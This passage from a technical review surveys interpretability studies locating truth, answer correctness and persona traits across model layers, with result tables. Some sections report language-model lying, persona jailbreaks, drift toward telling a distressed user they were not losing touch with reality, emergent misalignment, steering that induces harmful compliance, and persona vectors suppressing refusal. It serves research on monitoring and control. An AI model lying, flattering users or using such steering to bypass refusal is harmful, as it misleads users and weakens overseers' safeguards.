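Probes show where in a model truth can be read, but not which parts of the model produce correct answers. In *Truth Neurons*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) looked for individual neurons that produce them. They used six chat models with 3 to 13 billion parameters and TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions designed to elicit false answers, such as common misconceptions. Each question came with one correct and one incorrect option.

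They estimated how much each neuron in the attention and MLP blocks contributed to the probability of each option, and kept those that consistently favoured the correct one. These neurons were mostly in the middle layers, with a smaller group in later layers. The researchers then set them to zero:

| Model | Neurons | TruthfulQA, before → after | MMLU, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 35 | 65.7% → 58.6% | 62.1% → 62.7% |
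| Llama 3.2 3B | 114 | 55.6% → 49.9% | 51.9% → 44.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 655 | 50.8% → 49.4% | 50.8% → 28.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37 | 62.2% → 43.3% | 61.3% → 53.9% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 181 | 58.1% → 50.0% | 45.2% → 44.7% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 75 | 61.9% → 49.4% | 58.7% → 55.7% |

Setting the same number of random neurons to zero had almost no effect on TruthfulQA accuracy. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell below the 50% expected from guessing when the selected neurons were set to zero, even though there were only 37 of them, a tiny part of the model. The model may have started choosing the tempting wrong answers more often, or become worse at answering in the required format.

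The results for OLMo 2 7B give more reason for doubt. The model was already close to guessing on TruthfulQA, and removing its 655 neurons did much more damage to its score on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. Many of those neurons may help with multiple-choice questions in general. The layer distribution therefore only modestly supports the idea that a model's handling of truth itself depends on the middle layers.

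### Depth across models

The next table compares the layers from these studies with the layers from which Arditi and colleagues took their refusal directions.

| Model | Truth layer | Relative depth | How they found it | Refusal layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 6.7B | 20 of 32 | 0.63 | Best of five layers on unseen topics (Azaria and Mitchell) | not tested |
| Llama 2 7B | 16 of 32 | 0.50 | Best of five layers on unseen topics (Azaria and Mitchell) | 14 |
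| Llama 2 13B | 15 of 40 | 0.38 | End of the patching effect at the full stop (Marks and Tegmark) | 26 |
| Llama 2 13B | 14 of 40 | 0.35 | Largest separation (Bürger and colleagues) | 26 |
| Llama 3 8B | 12 of 32 | 0.38 | Largest separation (Bürger and colleagues) | 12 |
| Llama 3 8B | 11 of 32 | 0.34 | Highest probe accuracy (Ravfogel and colleagues) | 12 |
| Gemma 7B | 16 of 28 | 0.57 | Largest separation (Bürger and colleagues) | 14 |

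In both models that appear twice, different methods give layers only one apart. Across models, the layer's position varies from about a third of the way through to nearly two thirds. The truth and refusal layers are close together in three of the four models with results for both, but they are twelve layers apart in Llama 2 13B, so a developer cannot assume that one "middle layer" will suit both concepts.

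The information can persist in layers after the peak. In Llama 3 8B, Ravfogel and colleagues' probe stayed above 95% accuracy through all the middle and last layers, whereas Azaria and Mitchell's accuracy in Llama 2 7B fell by 12 points between layer 16 and the last layer. This may be because Ravfogel and colleagues used only statements about which languages people speak, while Azaria and Mitchell tested on new topics. Late layers may still separate true from false statements, but in a way that transfers less well between topics.

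### Steering with truth directions

In *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023), Li, Patel and colleagues made an early attempt to steer a model toward truthfulness. They used linear probes to link truthfulness to particular attention heads, the separate units of an attention block. As the model wrote its answer, they shifted those heads' activations along the difference between the mean activations for true and false statements. Marks and Tegmark went further by testing truth directions on a different kind of statement from the kind used to find them.

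They added a direction to the hidden states at the end of false Spanish translations, or subtracted it for true ones, and asked the model to label the statement. Let $D$ be the average probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE". For false statements, the effect of steering is

$$\frac{D_{\text{false, steered}} - D_{\text{false}}}{D_{\text{true}} - D_{\text{false}}}.$$

If $D$ is normally −0.4 for false statements and 0.6 for true ones, and steering raises the first to 0.45, the effect is 0.85. An effect of 1 means that the model treats false statements just as it normally treats true ones. The table gives the results for Llama 2 13B:

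| Training data | Direction | False to true | True to false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and negations | Linear probe | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Cities and negations | Difference in means | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Linear probe | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference in means | 0.70 | 0.54 |

The difference in means worked much better for steering than the linear probe, although both classified the Spanish statements about equally well. Classification accuracy is therefore a poor guide to which direction will steer best, even at the same layer. This fits a later finding by Tiwari and colleagues that much of what a truth probe detected in Gemma 2 9B had little effect on the answer.

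The last row casts some doubt on the claim that these directions represent truth. A direction for likely text had a large effect, even though it detects truth poorly on other datasets. For Spanish translations, the likely statements and the true ones are nearly the same, so steering towards either could produce the answer "TRUE". Repeating the experiment on negated statements, where the two differ, would be a better test.

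Neither Marks and Tegmark's experiment nor the one by Ravfogel and colleagues shows which layer is best for steering. Marks and Tegmark changed several layers at once. Ravfogel and colleagues steered Llama 3 8B only at layer 11, where their probe was most accurate. Steering there tended to raise the probability of the correct answer, even after misleading false sentences, but other layers might have worked better.

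Some evidence suggests that the choice of layer matters a lot for interventions on lying. *Interpretability of LLM Deception* (2024) describes deception as developing in three successive stages across a model's layers. Patching experiments traced lying to a small set of layers and attention heads, which belonged to the third stage in every model tested. Steering reduced lying effectively only at these third-stage layers. To lie, a model has to represent a statement as false and output it anyway, so the best layers for preventing a lie may come later than the best layers for detecting a falsehood.

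## Whether the model's own answer is right

Truth probes classify statements written by researchers as true or false, but a user usually wants to know whether the model's own answer is correct. To train a probe for this, researchers ask a model thousands of questions and label its hidden states according to whether each answer was correct. The same question can therefore have different labels for different models.

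Tests of correctness probes need to rule out that a probe only recognises hard questions. Models get more of these wrong, so the probe can score well without detecting anything about a particular answer.

### Before the model answers

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, read the hidden state at the last token of a question, before the model had written anything. In six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, they computed the difference between the mean hidden state for trivia questions the model went on to answer correctly and the mean for those it got wrong. This difference predicted correctness poorly in early layers. The AUROC levelled off around the middle layer, and the best layer was usually in the second half of the model.

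For comparison, they trained classifiers on embeddings of the question text from a separate model. On trivia, one of these classifiers slightly beat the direction, so question difficulty could account for much of the signal there. The direction transferred better to new topics, with an AUROC 5 to 18 points above the best baseline on questions about which country a city is in, and 10 to 22 points above it on birth years. The direction also did well on simple sums but was close to chance on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) includes a simpler baseline that uses only the number of words in the prompt.

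### At the answer token

In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) let two Mistral 7B and two Llama 3 8B models answer freely on ten datasets, then trained probes at every layer and many tokens to predict whether the answers were correct. Middle to later layers usually worked best, but the choice of token also mattered a lot. The probes predicted correctness fairly well right after the question, less well as the model wrote, and best at the words that give the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about Connecticut's capital.

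The table gives the AUROC of probes at three tokens. The last column instead uses the lowest logit among the answer's tokens as a simple measure of the model's confidence. Winobias tests whether a model can identify which person a pronoun refers to.

| Model and task | End of question | End of reply | Answer token | Lowest answer logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct, trivia | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
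| Mistral 7B Instruct, Winobias | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.53 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, maths | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, trivia | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, Winobias | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.61 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, maths | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

The probe's advantage over output confidence ranges from large to small. In the base version of Mistral 7B, the lowest probability among the answer tokens did as well as the probe on trivia, scoring 0.85 to the probe's 0.84.

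Orgad and colleagues found that probes transferred poorly between tasks. They counted an AUROC of 0.4 as 0.6, to allow for signals that reverse between tasks, so no score could fall below 0.5. Most pairs of datasets scored above 0.5, but values slightly above it mean little. When they subtracted the score of their best logit baseline, little transfer remained except between tasks that need similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions. They conclude that models have several skill-specific signals of correctness instead of one universal signal. The GSM8K failure fits this, since the probes they trained on maths reached 0.72 at the end of the question.

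Orgad and colleagues also used the probe to choose between answers. They sampled 30 answers per question from Mistral 7B Instruct and kept the one the probe rated highest. Accuracy rose by 30 to 40 points in some groups of questions where the model usually answered wrongly or gave no answer much more often than the others. They take this as evidence that a model can encode the right answer even when it usually outputs a wrong one.

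Confident mistakes are harder to detect. On trivia, separate probes predicting whether the model would give many different answers to a question reached an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.90. For questions where it kept giving the same wrong answer, the AUROC was only 0.59 to 0.67. So the hidden states may reveal the model's uncertainty better than its errors.

### While the model reasons

When a model writes out its reasoning, a probe can be used to predict whether its answer will be right before it states one. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) studied Ouro-RLTT, a model with 2.6 billion parameters that runs the same 48 layers four times for each token. A probe on the first 48 tokens of reasoning, from replies that had not yet stated an answer, predicted success on logic puzzles with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the model's confidence in its tokens.

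On a second set of 1,164 puzzles, token confidence combined with simple features of the question predicted success about as well as the hidden states. Kirin then compared right and wrong replies to the same question, which holds difficulty constant. The probe scored the right reply higher in 74% of pairs, but there were only 73 pairs. A language model fine-tuned to read the same 48 tokens did about as well, so the text also contains much of the signal.

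Because the model runs the same layers repeatedly, Kirin could also test how the amount of processing affects probes at a single layer. It trained probes at layer 8 to pick the best of several finished answers, where chance was 28%. The probes succeeded 40% of the time on the first pass, 56% on the second and 63% on the third, which matched probes at the last layers. Layer 8 has the same weights on every pass, so the probes improved because of the additional processing before it. Kirin also steered the model along directions derived from probes, but this did not improve its answers.

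### Contrasting early and late layers

In *DoLa*, Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023) describe a way to use differences between layers to improve answers without a probe. They applied the logit lens to the 32-layer LLaMA 7B and saw that the prediction settled by the middle layers when the next token was a common word or a copy from the question, but kept changing into the last few layers when it was a name or a date. They reasoned that later layers add factual knowledge, and that favouring tokens whose probability rises late should make answers more factual.

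At each step, their method compares the last layer's prediction $q_N$ with the prediction $q_M$ from whichever candidate earlier layer differs from it most. It then scores each token $x$ by

$$\log \frac{q_N(x)}{q_M(x)},$$

and excludes tokens with less than a tenth of the top token's final probability. Suppose the question is the capital of Washington state, and "Seattle" goes from 0.40 at the earlier layer to 0.45 at the last, while "Olympia" goes from 0.02 to 0.30 (invented numbers). Seattle is still the likelier token, but its probability rose by a factor of 1.1 and Olympia's by 15, so the method picks Olympia.

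In four LLaMA models, this contrast between layers raised a combined score for truthful and informative answers on TruthfulQA by 12 to 17 points. Upper layers worked best for the contrast on TruthfulQA, while lower layers worked best on long news and encyclopedia passages and on reasoning problems. When Chuang and colleagues fixed a single layer for the contrast, layer 10 worked best on one sample of GSM8K and layer 2 on another.

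Queiroz Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, tested the method on ten models from seven families. They also corrected a scoring error. The original multiple-choice results added up scores that were not proper log-probabilities, which can favour answers of a certain length. With the correction, the gain for LLaMA 7B on one TruthfulQA measure, the share of probability on true answers, fell from 23 points to 11. The table gives that measure and the accuracy on FACTOR, a test of choosing the factual continuation of a news text, without and with the method:

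| Model | TruthfulQA | FACTOR |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.41 → 0.52 | 58% → 63% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.37 → 0.52 | 51% → 48% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.43 → 0.44 | 72% → 73% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.49 → 0.49 | 76% → 76% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.48 → 0.48 | 76% → 76% |
| OLMo 7B | 0.40 → 0.40 | 67% → 67% |
| Qwen 2 7B | 0.58 → 0.51 | 69% → 68% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.54 → 0.54 | 83% → 82% |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.56 → 0.56 | 85% → 86% |
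| Qwen 2 72B | 0.63 → 0.46 | 82% → 82% |

Queiroz Da Silva and colleagues used the best settings they found for each model, so poor tuning is unlikely to explain these results. They instead attribute them to a failure of the assumed layer pattern. With the logit lens, they found that correct and incorrect answers both had low probability until they began to rise at the same layer. For example, if the probabilities of Seattle and Olympia both start at 0.001, and Seattle's rises to 0.45 and Olympia's to 0.30, dividing by the earlier values leaves Seattle ahead. The researchers could not establish why models differ in this respect.

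### Steering medical answers

A more direct approach is to find where errors can be detected in the model's activations and steer there. Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, tried this with Llama 3.1 8B on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical exam questions. The model answered each of 10,178 training questions ten times, with written reasoning. Liu studied wrong answers to questions that the model got right at least six times out of ten, and called these "overthinking". The definition also required more than 200 tokens of reasoning, but over 99% of wrong answers were that long, so the label mostly applies to occasional slips.

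A probe on the last token of the finished reply separated these slips from correct answers with up to 81.5% accuracy, at layer 17 of 32. The correct answers came from the same questions, so question difficulty probably doesn't explain the result. Slips were much harder to tell apart from other kinds of error, with 71.6% accuracy compared with 66.7% for always guessing "other".

Liu then steered the model on 1,273 test questions, using 29 combinations of direction, layer and strength. At strength 1.5, the added vector was about 17% as long as the hidden state. Accuracy without steering was 65.1% in the main run and varied from 64.0% to 67.4% between runs, so each change in the table is relative to that run's own baseline:

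| Direction | Layer | Strength | Accuracy | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong to right, shared by all errors | 16 | 1.5 | 53.0% | −12.1 |
| Specific to the type of error | 16 | 1.5 | 65.0% | −0.2 |
| Specific to the type of error | 16 | 3.0 | 65.3% | +0.2 |
| Specific to the type of error | three layers in 13–17 | 1.5 | 64.6% | +0.2 |
| Specific to the type of error | five layers in 11–19 | 1.5 | 62.8% | −1.6 |
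| Specific to the type of error, from end of question | 16 | 1.5 | 66.4% | +1.6 |
| Overthinking probe | 14 | 1.5 | 65.4% | +0.2 |
| Overthinking probe | 17 | 1.5 | 66.7% | +1.5 |
| Overthinking probe | 17 | 3.0 | 61.4% | −3.8 |

None of the gains was statistically significant, while the two largest losses were. Nine settings on Qwen2.5 7B changed accuracy by less than one point. The tests can't rule out small gains, since the confidence interval for the second row runs from −2.8 to +2.4 points.

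Steering did change many answers. In that same row, it corrected 32.0% of the wrong answers and spoiled 17.4% of the right ones. Because the model was right more often than wrong, the two effects cancelled out:

$$0.320 \times 34.9 - 0.174 \times 65.1 \approx 11.2 - 11.3 \approx -0.2.$$

In Llama, Liu tried to steer answers to medical questions only at single layers 14, 16 and 17 and in wider bands between layers 11 and 19. To check that the code worked, Liu also used it to steer refusals, but at layers 26 to 28 and with strengths of up to 6. Refusals rose from 4 to 9 out of 50 prompts in the best case. The failure on medical questions is therefore evidence about the layers where errors were easiest to read, but only weak evidence about late layers.

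### Liu's diagnosis

Liu attributes the failure to entanglement, meaning that the error direction overlaps with directions the model needs to solve the task. To measure overlap, Liu averaged the directions for three types of error into a shared direction $\bar v$ and computed how much of each direction $v$ lies outside it:

$$s = \frac{\lVert v - \mathrm{proj}_{\bar v}\,v\rVert^2}{\lVert v\rVert^2}.$$

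If $\bar v$ is (1, 0) and $v$ is (0.94, 0.34), $s$ is about 0.12. The overthinking direction scored 0.119 and the refusal direction scored 0.999. This comparison favors refusal, because the average includes the overthinking direction but not the refusal direction. Almost any unrelated direction in a space of 4,096 dimensions would score close to 1. When Liu added refusal to the average, overthinking scored 0.335 and refusal scored 0.851.

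Deleting the overthinking direction at layer 16 provides better evidence. It lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, while deleting random directions had almost no effect on average. Liu acknowledges that the direction may share space with useful computation or may itself be necessary for correct reasoning. A logit-lens test adapted from Billa also suggested that the direction has little access to the output.

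A simpler obstacle is also that a fixed vector pushes every question the same way, but the correct option may be A for one question and D for the next. A direction that marks answers as right or wrong need not contain the right answer to each question. Steering toward refusal avoids this problem because the desired output is much the same for every prompt. Marks and Tegmark could likewise steer with a truth direction because their model only had to choose between "TRUE" and "FALSE".

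Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* that steering works better when the differences between individual training pairs point in similar directions, and when the two classes are better separated. Liu's probe shows that decent separation is not enough. Liu also replaced the fixed vector at layer 16 with a small neural network that computes a different change for each hidden state. This raised accuracy by 2.8 points: it corrected 140 wrong answers and made 104 correct ones wrong. Some wrong answers can therefore be corrected at that layer, but doing so seems to require more than one direction.

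Correctness probes can still help without changing any hidden state. When Liu discarded the 40% of test answers that a probe at layer 21 rated lowest, accuracy on the rest was 5.5 points higher. But the probe's AUROC on the test questions was only 0.610. Asking the model to state its confidence gave 0.635, although the changed prompt made the model's answers less accurate. Choosing the most common of ten answers raised accuracy by 7.4 points without discarding any questions, but used ten times the compute.

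## Persona traits

A model's persona is the character its replies express. Developers train chat models to have the persona of a helpful assistant, but prompts, long conversations and fine-tuning can shift it. A fixed steering vector should work better for character traits than it did for Liu's medical questions, because a developer who wants a model to flatter users less wants much the same change in every reply.

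### Persona vectors

In *Persona Vectors*, Runjin Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) computed directions for traits such as sycophancy (excessive agreeableness), malice and hallucination (making up information). For each trait, they wrote five pairs of system prompts, the standing instructions a chat model receives before a conversation, with one prompt in each pair to bring out the trait and one to suppress it. The model answered the same 20 questions under all ten prompts, which gave 100 replies of each kind. The persona vector at a layer is the difference between the mean hidden states of the two kinds of reply, after averaging over all the tokens in each reply.

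Both sides of the comparison use the same questions, so the effect of topic largely cancels out. This is an advantage over comparing harmful requests with harmless ones, although the two sides still differ in vocabulary and tone.

The layer for each trait was chosen by steering at every fourth layer and picking the one with the strongest effect. In Qwen2.5 7B, which has 28 layers, this was layer 20 for every trait except hallucination, where it was layer 16. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, it was layer 16 for every trait.

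"Persona Vectors: Monitoring and Controlling Character Traits in Language Models" used persona vectors to monitor a model's character and to detect shifts caused by fine-tuning. Its steering experiments mostly subtracted the vectors to suppress unwanted traits. The paper also proposed steering during training to prevent such shifts.

Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, repeated the steering at the recommended layers in both directions. They used the three traits above and three milder ones, such as humour, and had another language model score each reply for the trait and for coherence. Both adding and subtracting a vector eventually made the text incoherent, but adding one to bring out an extreme trait did so sooner and more abruptly. MMLU scores fell by at most 0.5% for every trait except hallucination, even at strengths where the text was already incoherent.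 Several of the refusal studies used MMLU to check for side effects, and this result suggests that it can miss serious ones.

A monitor for one concept can become less accurate when the model's persona changes. *Persona Perspectives* (2026) reports that probes trained without any persona gave politically slanted readings of truth and morality once the model adopted a liberal or conservative persona.

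### Where persona vectors change direction

Izawa and colleagues also compared each trait's persona vectors across layers. The direction changed gradually in the early layers, turned sharply when one attention block added its update (at layer 20 in Qwen2.5 7B and layer 14 in Llama 3.1 8B), and then stayed nearly constant up to the last layer. Hidden states for ordinary text did not follow this pattern, so the turn is not a general property of the residual stream at that depth.

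This may explain the layers Chen, Arditi and colleagues chose. They tested every fourth layer, so in Llama they skipped layer 14, where the turn occurs, and chose layer 16, the first one they tested after it. In Qwen they chose the layer where the turn occurs. Hallucination is an exception, because its best layer in Qwen was four layers before the turn.

In the attention blocks at the turn, three heads in each model contributed most to every trait's vector. Izawa and colleagues call them style modulation heads. Using system prompts that brought out the trait, they zeroed these heads in Qwen, then the top heads in layers 15 and 19. The trait scores dropped sharply, while coherence and MMLU scores stayed stable. Removing random heads had no such effect.

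Steering only these heads did less damage to the text than steering the residual stream. To compare the methods, the researchers averaged the highest trait score each reached at coherence levels of 80 or more out of 100. For humour in Qwen, this average was 17.8 when they steered the residual stream after the MLP, as in the original method, and 60.7 when they steered the three heads. Steering the heads worked best in 11 of 12 comparisons in Qwen and 9 of 12 in Llama. In Llama, however, steering the residual stream just after the attention block brought out harmful traits better.

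The paper's claim that a single attention layer governs persona is probably too strong. The paper describes layer 20 as the only layer in Qwen where steering the attention update had a large effect on most traits, but its experiment that removed heads included layers 15 and 19 because steering there had also raised trait scores. Two larger models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3 30B, had style modulation heads in several layers, and Gemma's persona vectors changed direction sharply more than once.

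Poonia and Jain, in *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, found a similar division of work across layers when the prompt assigned the model a persona. Early MLP layers turned the persona's tokens into richer representations, and middle attention layers used these to shape the output.

### The Assistant Axis

Extracting a persona vector requires choosing a trait in advance. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, instead looked for the main way personas differ. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and averaged the middle-layer hidden states of the replies for each role. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. The first component had a similar meaning in all three models, with fantastical characters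 at one end and professional roles such as evaluator and reviewer at the other, close to the models' default persona.

The Assistant Axis is the model's average state as the default assistant minus its average state when playing other roles. Adding it at a middle layer made models less likely to give harmful answers when a jailbreak told them to play a harmful character. Subtracting it made them more likely to claim to be human or to have another non-assistant identity. For example, Qwen normally named its developer when asked where it came from while playing an economist, but with the axis subtracted it claimed to have been born in São Paulo.

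Lu and colleagues also used the axis to track 15-turn conversations with simulated users. The models stayed close to the assistant end in coding and writing tasks but drifted away from it when users discussed emotional problems or the model's own consciousness. In one conversation, a user's family was worried about them, but Qwen told the user they were not losing touch with reality. A model's position on the axis in one turn moderately predicted its rate of harmful answers in the next, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. The correlations are limited partly because the axis measures distance from the assistant, not harmfulness. Angel and demon personas are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gives more harmful answers.

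To prevent drift, they capped the hidden state's movement away from the assistant. With $v$ as the axis at length one and $\tau$ as the lowest allowed score, each capped layer computes

$$\tilde h = h - \min(h\cdot v-\tau,\;0)\,v.$$

If $v$ is (1, 0) and $\tau$ is 3, capping moves a state at (1, 2) to (3, 2) and leaves one at (5, 2) unchanged. Ordinary steering would move both, so capping should interfere less with replies that need no correction.

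Capping had to cover several layers at once to have a useful effect. Lu and colleagues varied the depth and width of the band of capped layers in the two larger models and found the best trade-off between safety and ability at layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen and 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama. Capping these layers cut harmful answers to persona jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering the models' scores on four ability tests.

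These bands are well past the middle layer, where Lu and colleagues measured drift. Half of Llama's band is in the last fifth of the network, which Arditi and colleagues excluded from their search for refusal directions. But Lu and colleagues didn't compare the middle layer with others for monitoring, so their choice isn't evidence that the axis is easier to read there.

### Emergent misalignment

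Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can change its character well beyond that task. Betley et al. (2025) fine-tuned models to write insecure code and found that they also became hostile or harmful in conversations unrelated to programming, which they called emergent misalignment. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes this as training that pushes the model into a coherent "evil" persona. Soligo et al. (2025) and Turner et al. (2025) found that even a rank-one update, the smallest kind of LoRA, can cause emergent misalignment, so a small number of directions may be responsible.

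There are at least two ways to compute such a direction. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) subtracts the average hidden state of aligned replies from that of misaligned replies to the same 50 prompts, separately at each layer. The paper warns that the result may also capture differences in content or style. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (Cao, Lou and colleagues, 2026; not the SCANS team) compares models rather than replies. It runs the original and the fine-tuned model on the same 6,000 coding requests and averages the differences between their hidden states. It then adds this average difference to the original model at several layers, multiplied by three in the main experiments.

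The table gives the share of harmful requests in StrongREJECT, a set of 313, that each model answered harmfully and coherently:

| Model | Original | Fine-tuned on insecure code | Original with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.0% | 19.8% | 23.3% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 1.6% | 21.7% | 57.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.9% | 1.9% | 11.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.2% | 0.6% | 20.5% |

Steering had a larger effect than the fine-tuning it came from. In Gemma and Llama, fine-tuning slightly lowered the score, but adding three times the average change caused by fine-tuning raised it considerably. The steered models may therefore be doing something the fine-tuned ones do not.

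It is also unclear how much of this is emergent misalignment, since answering harmful requests can simply mean that refusal has failed. Betley and colleagues distinguish the two because their models could refuse a direct harmful request and still behave badly in open-ended conversation. Vectors from a model fine-tuned on secure code did not produce comparable increases, which helps somewhat by showing that the effect depends on what the model learned. Testing the steered models on open-ended questions would be more informative.

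Cao and colleagues tested steering on four groups of layers in Qwen3.5 27B, which has 64 layers. Steering layers 22 to 25 worked best, while steering only layers 24 and 25 had almost no effect. They conclude that steering higher layers does not induce misalignment. But layers 24 and 25 are part of the best group, and steering two layers instead of four also halves the number of interventions, so the weak result could come from too little steering. Steering strength matters a great deal in this model. In a separate test, the share of harmful answers rose from 0.3% at strength 1 to 37.4% at strength 2.5, then fell to zero at strength 5, when almost all replies were incoherent. A fair test would keep the total amount of steering constant and include layers well past 25.

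*BLOCK-EM* (2026) adds a penalty to keep fine-tuning from strengthening misalignment features at layer 20. With longer training, misalignment returned even when the researchers trained only the layers up to 20. Patching earlier layers also reduced the returned misalignment more than patching later ones. By contrast, when Lee and colleagues froze the early layers, harmful training changed what the later layers did. Training seems able to get around a defence by changing the layers either before or after it.

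### Differences between traits and models

Most studies of persona vectors cover only a few traits. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) tested 53 traits in Qwen3 8B and gpt-oss-20b, including traits of therapists, teachers and software agents. For each trait, the researchers steered the models at five layers and up to six strengths, and had gpt-oss-20b score how strongly the replies expressed the trait.

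Steering most often worked best at layer 20 in Qwen3 8B, followed by layer 25, and at layer 15 in gpt-oss-20b. The paper concludes that there is no universal best layer. The two models are closer in relative depth, since layer 20 of 36 is at 0.56 and layer 15 of 24 is at 0.63. Within a model, the best layers for different traits clustered tightly enough that one layer came close to the best for nearly all of them. However, only five layers were tested, so traits whose true best layers differ by two or three would look the same.

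Qwen3 8B and gpt-oss-20b differed in which traits steering could change. Zeng and colleagues called a trait natural if the model already expressed it strongly, steerable if a steering vector clearly increased it, and intractable if the method failed. Among 19 general traits, such as sarcasm and optimism, 16 were steerable in Qwen3 8B but only seven in gpt-oss-20b. All nine traits of software agents, such as resourcefulness, were natural in both models, which left little for steering to add. Steering most increased exaggerated or undesirable styles, including hyperbole, hallucination and excessive validation.

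In the extreme case of malice, the usual method could not produce a vector for gpt-oss-20b, because the model refused to write the malicious examples. Zeng and colleagues took the vector from a publicly available version of the model fine-tuned to be amoral, and added it to the original model. At layer 14, the average malice score reached 62 out of 100, though scores varied greatly between replies. In some replies, the model's written reasoning began to move towards harmful content, then flagged this and changed course. Failing to find a direction by prompting therefore doesn't show that the model lacks one, or that choosing a better layer would have fixed the problem.

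The audit did not test random vectors of the same length, so some gains may come from disturbing the model in any direction. Its cross-model results come from one model per family, and gpt-oss-20b graded its own replies.

### Are personas easiest to read late in the network?

In *Localizing Persona Representations in LLMs*, Cintas, Rateike and colleagues (2025) gave three 32-layer models statements that matched or did not match each of 14 personas, which covered personality traits, ethical theories and political views. They reduced the last token's hidden states to a few principal components and measured how far apart the two groups were. The distances were largest in layers 20 to 31, later than the middle layers that seem best for steering.

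Most of this increase in distance is probably an effect of scale. The table gives two measures for three traits in Llama 3 8B:

| Trait | Distance, layer 1 | Distance, layer 31 | Silhouette, layer 1 | Silhouette, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 0.40 | 27.57 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.37 | 27.47 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| Extraversion | 0.38 | 27.47 | 0.58 | 0.79 |

The distance between the groups grew about seventyfold, but the residual stream also grows with depth. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, report that the length of an unscaled persona vector rises from 0.1 at the bottom of the network to 4.9 at layer 20 and 61 at the top. The silhouette score corrects for scale. For each statement, let $a$ be its average distance to statements in its own group and $b$ its average distance to those in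 the other. The score is the average of

$$\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)},$$

which stays the same if every distance doubles. It rose much less, and it was already at least 0.5 at layer 1, where the model has done little more than look at individual words. Cintas and colleagues list scores only for layers 1 and 31, so most of the rise could have happened by the middle.

The task also differs from steering. The models only read statements such as "I am quiet and don't socialize much" and were not asked to adopt the persona. Cintas and colleagues did not edit any hidden states, and they acknowledge that their findings are correlational.

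Still, other studies suggest that personas become more distinct with depth. *DPN-LE* (2026) found that the MLP activations for high and low levels of a personality trait first separated at layer 12 of Llama 3 8B and layer 14 of Qwen2.5 7B, then moved further apart. *Many Are My Names* (2026) counted the sparse autoencoder features that different personas share in Llama 3.1 8B and found 57 at layer 7, 38 at layer 15 and 22 at layer 23. By contrast, *Beyond Static Personas* (2026) found most persona neurons in the middle layers of Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B. This is compatible with the other results if personas form largely in the middle layers and later layers keep and sharpen them.

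The steering results are also less concentrated in the middle than the usual description suggests:

| Model | Intervention | Best layers found | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | Adding a misalignment vector | 22–25 of 64 | 0.34–0.39 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Persona vectors | 16 of 32 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3 8B | Persona vectors, most common of 53 traits | 20 of 36 | 0.56 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Persona vectors, most common of 52 traits | 15 of 24 | 0.63 |
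| Qwen2.5 7B | Persona vectors, except hallucination | 20 of 28 | 0.71 |
| Qwen 3 32B | Capping the Assistant Axis | 46–53 of 64 | 0.72–0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Capping the Assistant Axis | 56–71 of 80 | 0.70–0.89 |

Cintas and colleagues' layers begin at a relative depth of 0.63, so they overlap with three or four of these rows. They differ most clearly from the results for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.5 27B, where steering worked best before that depth. None of the studies here measured both group separation and steering effect across layers for the same persona in the same model, and capping may work best at later layers than adding a vector does. The evidence supports reading a persona anywhere from the middle layers onwards, but it doesn't support steering at the layer where the groups are furthest apart.

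### Does persona control refusal?

Zhong and Li claim that a compliant persona suppresses refusal late in the network, after the model has already computed the refusal signal. Their strongest evidence comes from adding a compliant-persona vector to the hidden state and then deleting its direction at a single layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, the model refused 97% of harmful requests without steering and 2% with the added vector. The table gives the refusal rate when they also deleted the direction:

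| Layer of deletion | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6% | 31.9% |
| 18 | 1.9% | 28.1% |
| 20 | 96.8% | 67.1% |
| 22 | 85.9% | 75.7% |
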